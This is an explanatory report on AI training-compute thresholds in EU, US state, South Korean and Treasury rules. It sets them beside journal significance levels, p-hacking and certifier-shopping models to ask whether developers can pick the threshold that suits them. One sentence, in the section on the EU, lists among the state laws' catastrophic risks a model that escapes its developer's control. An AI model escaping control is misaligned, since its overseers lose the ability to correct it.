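# Different compute thresholds in AI law: whether developers can choose the one that suits them, and how to design rules that prevent it

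## What do AI compute thresholds do, and which are in force?

An AI compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, above which extra legal duties apply to an AI model or the company that made it. In the European Union, the heaviest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set the threshold for the most advanced models ten times higher, at 10^26, and attach other conditions to some or all of the duties. A company that trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and sells it in Europe and the United States must therefore test it for large-scale dangers and report serious incidents under EU law, but has no duties for it under California's frontier AI statute. This raises the worry that developers could choose the threshold that suits them, much as a scientist whose result misses one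 journal's standard of statistical significance may find a journal with a looser one. Whether they can do this depends on what the thresholds measure and on what happens to a company that crosses them.

### What the numbers count

Training an AI model means running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts.

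The legal thresholds are total numbers of operations, and people easily confuse them with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain the difference using Nvidia's A100 chip in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a defence of such thresholds from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, 20,000 chips would take roughly half a year to perform 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because no chip runs at top speed all the time. Even specialist papers confuse the two measures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, and Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* both describe the thresholds as operations per second, although no existing computer comes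 near 10^26 operations per second.

A developer can work out the total before training starts. For a language model of the standard design, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which lands between the European line and the American one. The laws also count some later stages of training, such as fine-tuning on specialised data, and those counting rules leave developers some room of their own.

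### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators care about danger, which Heim and Koessler link to compute through several steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, the error it makes in predicting its training data or similar data, and this relationship is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. A model with lower loss tends to do better at practical tasks. That means it can do more harm if misused, and more people will rely on it, which makes its failures more serious. Each of these links is imprecise. Performance on some tasks gets worse with scale before it improves, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler accept these limits and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

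Supporters of compute thresholds make a practical case for them. A regulator would prefer to know what a model can do, but finding out takes a finished model and expensive tests, which go out of date quickly. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and they have every reason to do so when a run will occupy tens of thousands of chips. A law can therefore impose duties during training, such as protecting the model's parameters against theft. Compute is also cheap to check. Regulators can calculate it from the model's specifications or from hardware records, and a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design.

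Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 training run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 run about $7 million, counting only the computing for the final run and assuming a low rental price for chips. A threshold that high spares universities and most start-ups without a separate exemption. But by the figures Heim and Koessler cite, the amount of AI computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so smaller companies will gradually be able to afford runs that cross a fixed threshold.

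Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer who trains with less of it will normally get a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. This holds if the training method stays the same. Better methods produce equally capable models with less compute, which Heim and Koessler treat as ordinary progress that a regulator can answer by updating the threshold. When they wrote in 2024, the first large training run accounted for nearly all of a model's compute, but they warned that this stage might come to matter less.

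Heim and Koessler conclude from these strengths and weaknesses that the threshold should serve only as an "initial filter". A company whose model crosses it should have to notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks. The test results should then decide which safeguards the model needs. The principle is that a crude measure should trigger only light or reversible duties, and that heavier ones need a better measure. Other fields use thresholds in the same way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks of their services, and the US Environmental Protection Agency begins a full ecological risk assessment only once contamination passes a screening level. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, because discrimination in hiring software, breaches of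 copyright and ordinary liability for damage have little to do with how large a model is.

The threshold determines which developers must test their models, so if a model just below the threshold is dangerous, the regulator may have no test results that show it.

### Where 10^26 came from

The American threshold of 10^26 operations goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies developing models trained with more computation than that had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

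The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and again in SB 53, which he signed a year later. Both bills also use the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". CSIS describes the order as the reference point for most US state bills and as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were writing their own chapter on general-purpose models at the time and chose a lower figure. South Korea's drafters also considered the American standard when they chose 10^26.

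So four of the five existing AI safety laws share the 10^26 threshold more because lawmakers borrowed it than because anyone independently found that danger begins there. Heim and Koessler also report that the compute used in notable training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest models need only about 20 months to get from Europe's threshold of 10^25 to the 10^26 used elsewhere.

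### The thresholds in force

The table lists each law's compute threshold, any further condition, main duties and starting date. The state rows are based on the enacted texts: the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025); the bill that rewrote New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026); and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The Korean row is based on a summary by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). A "large" company is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

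| Law and category | Compute threshold | Further condition | Main duties | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP, as an indication | Model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: model with systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |
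| California SB 53: frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | None | Transparency report for each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53: large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Large | The above, plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
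| New York RAISE Act: large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Large, and the same link to New York | The above, plus framework, risk summaries and registration | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | None | Transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Large | The above, plus registration, framework and a yearly independent audit | Registration 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
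| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP or more | Cutting-edge technology, and likely wide and significant impact on fundamental rights | Manage risks over the model's whole life, monitor incidents, submit the results to the ministry | 22 January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
| US Treasury outbound investment rule | Above 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 operations | US investor, and an AI developer with ties to China | Notify the Treasury, or refrain from investing | 2 January 2025 |

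Among the safety laws that existed at the start of 2026, only New York's got a new threshold during the year. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models above 10^26 operations that had also cost at least $100 million in compute. According to CSIS, it had a second tier, with a compute cost threshold of $5 million, for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. Governor Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The amendments removed the distillation tier and replaced the condition on the model's compute cost with the $500 million cutoff for the developer's revenue. The start date also moved, to 1 January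 2027, according to the state's consolidated code in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed its act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

California's thresholds remain in force but are under review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Any change to the thresholds would require a new act. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. The statute directs it to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are close to Heim and Koessler's reasons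 for using compute.

The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It can revise the 10^23 figure even more easily, because that figure comes from guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The CSIS comparison, which runs to June 2026, lists both figures unchanged.

### What the EU's lines attach to

The European thresholds apply to each model, regardless of its provider's revenue. A provider, the EU's term for a company that develops a model and places it on the market, must meet the duties for each model that qualifies. A small company with a single model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP faces the same classification as Google.

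The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute as a rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose. The Act itself defines general-purpose models by their generality and their ability to perform many different tasks. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that a very capable model could spread through society. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. However, the provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model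 that is below the threshold.

CSIS also finds that the EU covers a wider set of harms than any American state. In the EU, a serious incident can be the death of one person, a violation of fundamental rights or damage to the environment. The state laws concentrate on catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A developer whose model exceeds both the EU and state compute thresholds therefore still has different work to do under each set of laws.

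### What California's line attaches to

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained at least one such model, or has started training one and intends to exceed that threshold. The definition says "has trained" and contains no expiry date, so on a plain reading a company that crossed the threshold once and then returned to smaller models is still a frontier developer. Illinois's definition uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of", which may leave such a company more room to argue that it no longer qualifies.

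CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developers have revenues of at least $500 million. The statute is wider than that. Revenue separates the large frontier developers from the rest, and the rest have duties too:

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with basic facts: contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Every frontier developer | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
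| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and any role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Report of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger | Every frontier developer | The frontier model involved |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | The company |
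| Protection for employees who report dangers | Every frontier developer | The company |
| Published frontier AI framework, reviewed every year and binding on the company | Large frontier developers | The company, for all its frontier models |
| Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | The company, for all its frontier models |

The law's central requirement is a frontier AI framework, a document in which the company explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it guards unreleased models, and when it brings in outsiders. The company sets its own capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a filter to identify which developers must examine their models, then using test results to decide what further measures apply.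 The law follows this design, except that developers write the rules for the second step themselves.

Very few of these duties extend to a company's smaller models. The framework has to cover the developer's frontier models, and the transparency report is due when a frontier model is released. The whistleblower rules apply to the company as a whole, but they concern catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks from a frontier model. A large company with one model at 2 × 10^26 operations and ten others at 5 × 10^25 would therefore have to write a framework and publish a report only for the largest. If something went wrong with any of the other ten, the act would encourage the company to report it but not require it to. In the EU, all eleven models would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

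The revenue cutoff is based on gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of any company that controls the developer or shares an owner with it. A small laboratory inside a large corporate group therefore counts as large from the start. An independent start-up can train a model far above 10^26 and stay in the lighter category until the January after a year in which its revenue passes $500 million.

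Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties and also face lighter enforcement. They are legally required to publish and report, but the penalty clauses in California, New York and Illinois set fines only for large frontier developers. California's attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The New York and Illinois clauses allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

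California's legislature explained in the act's findings that it wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that models from these smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions almost word for word, including both numerical thresholds, so a company that is a large frontier developer in one state will usually be one in all three. The laws differ in what each state adds.

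New York's amended act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good grounds to believe one has happened. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of supervision. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the scheme and can write further reporting rules without new legislation, a power that California's agencies lack. The New York act omits whistleblower protection and exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

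Illinois has the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules, and it also requires developers to renew their disclosure statements every year. Its larger addition is that, from 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and transparency provisions. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. According to CSIS, drafts of the California and New York laws also required some form of outside evaluation, but both legislatures removed it from the final versions.

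The same thresholds therefore trigger different duties in different states. For a developer that crosses 10^26 operations and $500 million, Illinois will require an annual outside audit and reporting within three days, New York will require the three-day reporting but not the audit, and California will require neither.

### South Korea

South Korea also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but combines it with two other conditions. Shin & Kim report that the AI Basic Act's safety duties apply only if a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. A developer with a very large model could therefore argue that the duties don't apply because its technology is no longer state of the art, an argument that wouldn't work in California. The Korean threshold also covers a model trained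 with exactly 10^26 operations, while the American laws require more than that, but this difference is unlikely to matter in practice.

The duties fall on the developer that trained the system, but they can also fall on a company further down the chain if it changes the system substantially. Drawing on the decree and non-binding ministry guidelines, Eichen describes a risk management programme in which staff independent of the development and business teams update assessments every quarter. Developers must tell the Ministry of Science and ICT about a safety incident within 24 hours, send a first response report within seven days, and report how they resolved it within 15 days. They must submit their documentation within three months of determining whether a system meets the conditions.

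The ministry has promised an enforcement grace period of at least a year from January 2026, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a loss of life. The act caps fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so a leading developer would have more to fear from a corrective order or bad publicity.

### One rule with several compute lines

Unlike the safety laws, the US Treasury's outbound investment rule is meant to keep American money and expertise from helping China develop sensitive technology, and its duties fall on the investor. It is relevant here because it contains several compute thresholds and nobody can choose among them. An American who wants to invest in a Chinese developer must notify the Treasury if the developer's AI system was trained with more than 10^23 operations. Above 10^25 operations, the investment is illegal. For a system trained mainly on biological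 sequence data, such as DNA, the prohibition begins at 10^24. Separate provisions depend on the system's purpose, so investment in a developer of an AI system built exclusively for military use is prohibited regardless of compute.

The Treasury's investment rule uses compute in a way Heim and Koessler thought it should not be used, because the compute figure decides the outcome and no test of the model follows. That may be acceptable for an investment rule, since a mistaken prohibition means an investor loses one deal, and the Treasury has no practical way to test a Chinese company's model before the investment is made.

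### How many models fall between the lines

The practical size of the gap depends on how many models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS takes its count from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models. As of May 2026, Epoch counted around fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). The EU's top tier therefore held about six times as many models as California's frontier category.

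The count for the higher category is probably too low. Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so Epoch can list only the models for which outsiders have enough information to estimate it, and a missing estimate doesn't mean that a model is small. The states will not fill this gap by themselves. SB 53 does not require developers to include the compute figure in their transparency reports, even though that figure determines whether they must publish a report.

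## What happens when authors can choose among journals with different significance levels?

In a simple case, a researcher has a result with a p-value of 0.03. One journal accepts only results below 0.005 and another accepts anything below 0.05, so the researcher sends the paper to the second. Few journals have explicit rules like these, but the arithmetic is easy to work out, and economists have studied the more general problem of applicants who choose among certifiers of different strictness.

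### P-values and significance levels

Suppose a researcher gives a new drug to some patients and a placebo to others, and the first group ends up with lower blood pressure. Chance would produce some difference between the groups even if the drug did nothing. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one she observed if the drug has no effect, an assumption called the null hypothesis. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the drug were useless, about 3% of such trials would show a difference at least that large. It does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the drug is useless, because that also depends on how plausible it was before the trial that the drug works.

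The significance level, or alpha, is the p-value below which researchers call a result statistically significant. At a level of 0.05, one in twenty tests of an ineffective drug will give a significant result by luck. A lower level produces fewer of these false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. A test's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers can raise it by studying more people.

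### How far journals really differ

*Statistical Guidance to Authors at Top-Ranked Journals across Scientific Disciplines* (2022) surveyed the websites of 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 disciplines, as they stood in November 2019. Only 53 gave any guidance on statistical significance. Thirty of these asked authors to report the level they had used, which leaves the choice to the author. Two advised a level of 0.05, and one advised 0.01. A result with a p-value of 0.03 would therefore have missed the advised level at only one of the 330 journals.

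Journals' unwritten standard matters more than their written ones. *The Scientist* reported on a *Nature* commentary, backed by more than 800 researchers, that argued for abandoning statistical significance. One complaint was that journals prefer results with p-values below 0.05, so scientists ignore interesting findings above that threshold or choose data and methods that bring the p-value below it. If most journals share that preference, authors gain little by looking for one with a looser significance level.

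Significance levels differ a lot between fields. *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: geneticists who scan the whole genome require a p-value below 5 × 10^-8, and particle physicists use a "five sigma" rule, which corresponds to roughly 3 × 10^-7. But a geneticist cannot avoid the genetics level by sending a genome scan to a psychology journal, and that level is also less strict than it looks. *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) points out that geneticists still hold the overall false positive rate at 5%, and use the tiny level only to correct for the number of tests. If a study tests a million genetic variants, dividing 0.05 by a million gives exactly 5 × 10^-8, so this level is as strict for the whole study as 0.05 is for a single test.

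PCI RR comes closest to offering authors a choice of standards. It is a service that reviews registered reports, in which researchers submit their study plan before they have the results. Participating journals agree to accept any paper that PCI RR recommends without reviewing it again, but each may add conditions, including a minimum strength of evidence, such as a certain level of statistical power. The same study can therefore qualify at one journal but not at another. However, this condition applies to the strength of evidence that the authors planned for, so they can't wait for a disappointing p-value and then look for a journal that will accept it.

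### The argument over 0.005

Benjamin and some seventy co-authors want to lower the default significance level for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. Their main argument is that a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence. They measure this with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. Under reasonable assumptions, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.5 to 3.4. They estimate that in psychology the odds that a tested effect is real are only about 1 to 10 before the experiment. Multiplying those odds by 3.4 leaves them at about 3 to 1 against the effect. A p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 14 to 26, which would make the effect more likely to be real than not.

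They also cite attempts to repeat published experiments. In psychology, 50% of the original findings with p-values below 0.005 were replicated, against 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics the figures were 85% and 44%, based on only 16 studies. Researchers would need samples about 70% larger to keep the same power at the stricter level.

Lakens and colleagues agree that 0.05 should not be a universal standard, but they object to replacing it with another arbitrary number. They note that p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until the result is significant, probably explains part of the poor replication record of results just below 0.05. If so, the replication figures overstate what a lower level would achieve. They doubt that anyone knows the prior odds well enough to set a rule for many disciplines. And if every new study needs a larger sample, there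 will be less money for replications, and researchers may avoid groups that are hard to recruit, such as people with rare genetic variants.

They propose instead that researchers choose and justify their own significance level before collecting data, ideally with reviewers checking the reasons at that point. Much of the harm in choosing a threshold comes from choosing it after the result is known. A researcher who commits to 0.05 in advance doesn't know whether her p-value will be 0.03 or 0.3, so she cannot fit the level to the result.

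Benjamin and colleagues have a good case that readers trust p-values near 0.05 too much, but Lakens and colleagues are more convincing on whether one level can suit every kind of study. Neither group wants journals to reject every result above 0.005. Benjamin's group says that its proposal is not a standard for publication, and that journals should still publish results between 0.005 and 0.05 if authors label them "suggestive". Habibzadeh (2024) reports in *On the use of receiver operating characteristic curve analysis* that no proposed replacement for 0.05 had won universal acceptance.

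### When one acceptance is enough

If journals did enforce different significance levels, a paper would still need only one journal to accept it. A result would therefore be published if it met the loosest standard among the journals available to its author, and adding a stricter journal would not keep weak results out of print.

If a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and its tests have 80% power at the 0.05 level, then on average 80 of the true hypotheses and 45 of the 900 false ones (5%) will give significant results. At the 0.005 level, with the same sample sizes, power drops to about 50%, and the average number of false hypotheses with significant results falls to 4.5.

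| Results with a p-value | True | False | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Below 0.005 | about 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| Between 0.005 and 0.05 | about 30 | 40.5 | 57% |

The first two rows follow from a formula that Benjamin and colleagues use:

share of false results = αφ / (αφ + (1 − β)(1 − φ)),

where α is the significance level, φ is the proportion of tested hypotheses that are false, and 1 − β is the power. The last row is the difference between the other two, and it contains the results that only the looser journal will accept.

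If there were only one journal and it used a threshold of 0.05, 36% of its results would be false. Suppose a stricter journal opens and attracts every result with a p-value below 0.005. The older journal is left with the results in the last row, 57% of which are false, although it has not changed its rules. The field still publishes the same 125 results, 45 of them false.

How much damage this does depends on whether readers know each journal's significance level. Readers who do can rely on the stricter journal and treat the other's results as leads to follow up. They are better off with two journals than with one, because they can use the journal's name to judge how strong the evidence is. Readers who know only that a result was published have to give all 125 results the same credence, which is too little for the strong ones and too much for the weak ones. Authors writing for such readers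 have no reason to choose the stricter journal.

Closing the looser journal would suppress about 30 true findings along with the 40 false ones, so it is not clearly an improvement. The share of false findings also depends heavily on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses were true instead of a tenth, only about 13% of the results in the looser journal would be false.

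### What keeps strict certifiers in business

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains why applicants who can choose their judge don't all choose the most lenient one. The applicants can be authors, companies issuing securities or sponsors of a technical standard, and all of them need a certifier's endorsement to persuade users. The applicant first picks a certifier, which studies the proposal and decides whether to endorse it. The users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the proposal, but its endorsement is more persuasive.

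Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a compact version of the mathematics. The value of a proposal to users is

U = a + b + c,

where a is the part of its quality that everyone can see, b is a hidden part that only the certifier can discover, and c stands for concessions, such as a promise to license patents cheaply. The certifier endorses the proposal if U + απ is at least zero. Here π is the applicant's profit and α is the weight that the certifier gives to it (unrelated to the significance level). A certifier with α = 0 cares only about users.

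In a simple example without concessions, the profit is 1 and the hidden quality b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The visible quality is −0.4, so users will refuse the proposal unless an endorsement changes their minds.

| Certifier's weight on the applicant's profit | Endorses if b is at least | Chance of endorsement | Value users expect after endorsement | What users do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
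| 0 | 0.4 | 30% | 0.3 | Adopt |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 60% | 0 | Just willing to adopt |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 70% | −0.1 | Refuse |

The friendliest certifier is the most likely to endorse the proposal, but users know how lenient it is and ignore its endorsement. The applicant does best with the middle one, which is as friendly as a certifier can be while still persuading users. A stronger proposal, with a visible quality of −0.1, could use a certifier with a weight of 0.9 and win endorsement 90% of the time. Applicants therefore use strict certifiers when their proposals look doubtful and they need a convincing endorsement. These applicants also have to make larger concessions.

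The opposite happened in the journal example, where authors with weak results went to the loose journal. The cases differ because an applicant in Lerner and Tirole's model chooses a certifier before anyone has discovered the hidden quality, whereas an author with a p-value of 0.03 already knows that the strict journal will reject her.

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on a database of nearly 60 standard-setting organisations. As the model predicts, organisations more oriented towards sponsors asked for fewer concessions and were more common in mature fields of technology, where proposals are probably better. The link between sponsor orientation and concessions was stronger where many organisations competed. These findings support the model only modestly, because they are correlations across organisations and maturity is a rough measure of proposal quality.

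Lerner and Tirole also find that regulating the choice of certifier cannot improve on free choice when a proposal is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when a proposal is attractive. But these results depend on users understanding how strict each certifier is, and readers who see only that a paper was published don't know how strict the journal was.

Journals make that harder by not disclosing which papers they reject. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) uses journals as its main example in a model with two tiers of certifier. The top tier approves only high-quality work, and the second approves anything acceptable. Many authors start at the top and move down after a rejection, so readers suspect that a paper in a second-tier journal has already been rejected elsewhere. That stigma encourages more authors to try the top tier first, which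 makes the suspicion more accurate. It also gives top journals with market power a reason to keep rejections secret, because the stigma makes their own approval more valuable.

In the model, forcing journals to publish their rejections benefits authors as a group but leaves readers knowing less about quality. This is probably because an author who went straight to the second tier could then show that nobody had rejected her paper, so more authors would skip the top journals, which would sort fewer papers. Farhi and colleagues also mention state licensing and professional exams, where applicants don't choose their certifier. AI laws may resemble these more than they resemble journals.

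### Authors who keep testing until they pass

So far the author has had one fixed result. However many journals she submits it to, a false hypothesis cannot pass more often than the loosest significance level allows. If she can run the study again, that limit disappears. Two independent attempts at the 0.05 level give a false hypothesis a 9.75% chance of passing, and the chance grows with every further attempt, even if all journals use the same level.

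Authors can calculate a p-value before they submit, so they know whether another attempt is worthwhile. Fourie's *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* models screening tools that authors can run themselves. When some authors game the screen and others don't, the value of a journal's approval depends on how hard it is to get past the screen rather than on what the screen detects.

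McCloskey and Michaillat (2024), in *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, work out how strict a significance level must be if researchers behave this way. An earlier version, *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020), contains the full derivation. The researcher runs one test after another and stops when she gets a significant result or runs out of time. Let γ be the probability that she can complete any given attempt before the deadline. If the effect she is looking for doesn't exist, the average number of attempts she begins is

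1 / (1 − γ(1 − α)),

and the share of reported studies with a false positive is α times that number. With γ = 0.8 and a level of 0.05, she begins about 4.2 attempts, and about 21% of reported studies contain a false positive instead of the advertised 5%.

The obvious repair is to divide 0.05 by 4.2 and set the level at 0.012. But a stricter level takes longer to reach, so researchers respond by making more attempts, about 4.8 on average, and the false positive rate comes out at 5.7%. McCloskey and Michaillat solve for the level that still works after researchers have adjusted to it:

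α* = α(1 − γ) / (1 − αγ).

For γ = 0.8 this is about 0.0104, roughly a fifth of the original level. Researchers p-hack more at the new level, but it is strict enough that the false positive rate is 5% even with the extra attempts.

The figure of one fifth comes from medicine, where McCloskey and Michaillat estimate γ from the share of approved studies that researchers either never started or stopped early. That share was between 14% and 24%, depending on how they counted. This indirect measure probably suits clinical trials better than work on existing data, where a new analysis may take minutes. If γ were 0.99, the significance level would have to be about 0.0005. When successive analyses use much the same data, their results tend to be similar, and under fairly general conditions this makes the correction stricter than necessary. The formula also implies stricter levels for teams with more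 time, money and staff, since they can make more attempts.

The correction assumes that every researcher faces the same significance level. If most journals moved to 0.01 but one that readers trusted equally stayed at 0.05, researchers could stop at their first result below 0.05 and submit it there. With γ = 0.8, the false positive rate would return to 21%. It would stay lower only if readers gave less credit to that journal's results, giving researchers a reason to aim for the stricter level.

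## Can a developer choose which AI threshold applies to it?

A developer mostly cannot choose its threshold, because it has to comply with every AI law that applies to it. It can avoid some laws by staying out of a market. Congress could also change which American laws apply, but that would affect every developer.

### The lowest threshold and the highest

An author whose result has a p-value of p can publish if p is below the significance level α of the first journal, or of the second, or of any other:

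p < the highest α.

Now take a developer whose model used training compute C, and call the thresholds in its markets T₁, T₂ and so on. It has no duties only if C is at or below T₁, and at or below T₂, and at or below all the others:

C ≤ the lowest T.

Unlike the author, a developer can't choose between regimes, because the regimes in all its markets apply at once. Lawyers call this cumulative application. The developer has duties somewhere as soon as C exceeds the lowest threshold among its markets. If it could pick one regime and be exempt from the others, it would pick the one with the highest threshold and have duties only above that.

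The two rules give different answers only for models between the European and American thresholds, about fifteen by Epoch AI's count.

A country that adopts a new threshold can add to developers' duties but can't remove any, because other countries' laws still apply. A threshold of 10^27 would therefore relieve no developer of existing duties, while one of 10^24 would give new duties to many developers who sell there. New journals have the opposite effect, since one with a looser significance level lets more results into print and a stricter one keeps nothing out.

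But duties in some jurisdictions give less protection than duties in all of them. A company with a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP must report serious incidents to the European authorities, but not to California's Office of Emergency Services. Some European duties also protect people elsewhere, since a company that secures its parameters against theft to comply with European rules has secured them for everyone. Other safeguards may apply only in Europe. For example, a company could block dangerous questions about biology for European users and answer them for Americans.

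The formula also assumes that the developer sells the same model everywhere. A developer could instead train two models separately, one with 9 × 10^24 FLOP for Europe and one with 9 × 10^25 for the United States. Each would be just under the local threshold, so the developer would avoid the heavier duties in both places. This is the nearest a developer can come to choosing which threshold applies to it. But its European customers would get a model trained with a tenth of the compute used for the American one, and may buy from a competitor instead.

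### What connects a developer to each law

Cumulative application depends on the laws reaching companies based elsewhere, and all four of the laws compared here can do so.

The EU AI Act has the clearest rule. Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is established. Supplying a model free of charge counts if done in the course of a commercial activity. A Californian company that offers its model to customers in France is therefore a provider under the Act even if it has no European office, and moving the company or its data centres would not change that.

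South Korea's AI Basic Act has an effects test in Article 4, which extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This may reach further than the European rule, because a company could affect Korean users without trying to sell to them.

New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It therefore applies to a company that trains its model in Texas but has customers in New York, and to one whose researchers work in Manhattan but whose customers are all abroad. To escape the act, a developer would have to stop developing, deploying and operating its frontier models in New York altogether.

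SB 53 has no territorial clause. Gluck points out that it is not limited to companies based in California, and that Governor Newsom presented it as a blueprint for places beyond the state. But California cannot necessarily regulate every developer in the world. Its courts generally presume that a statute does not govern conduct wholly outside the state, and they can hear a case against a company only if it has some connection with California. A developer with no staff, computers or customers there would have a strong defence. Uncertainty about the law's reach matters little for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in California.

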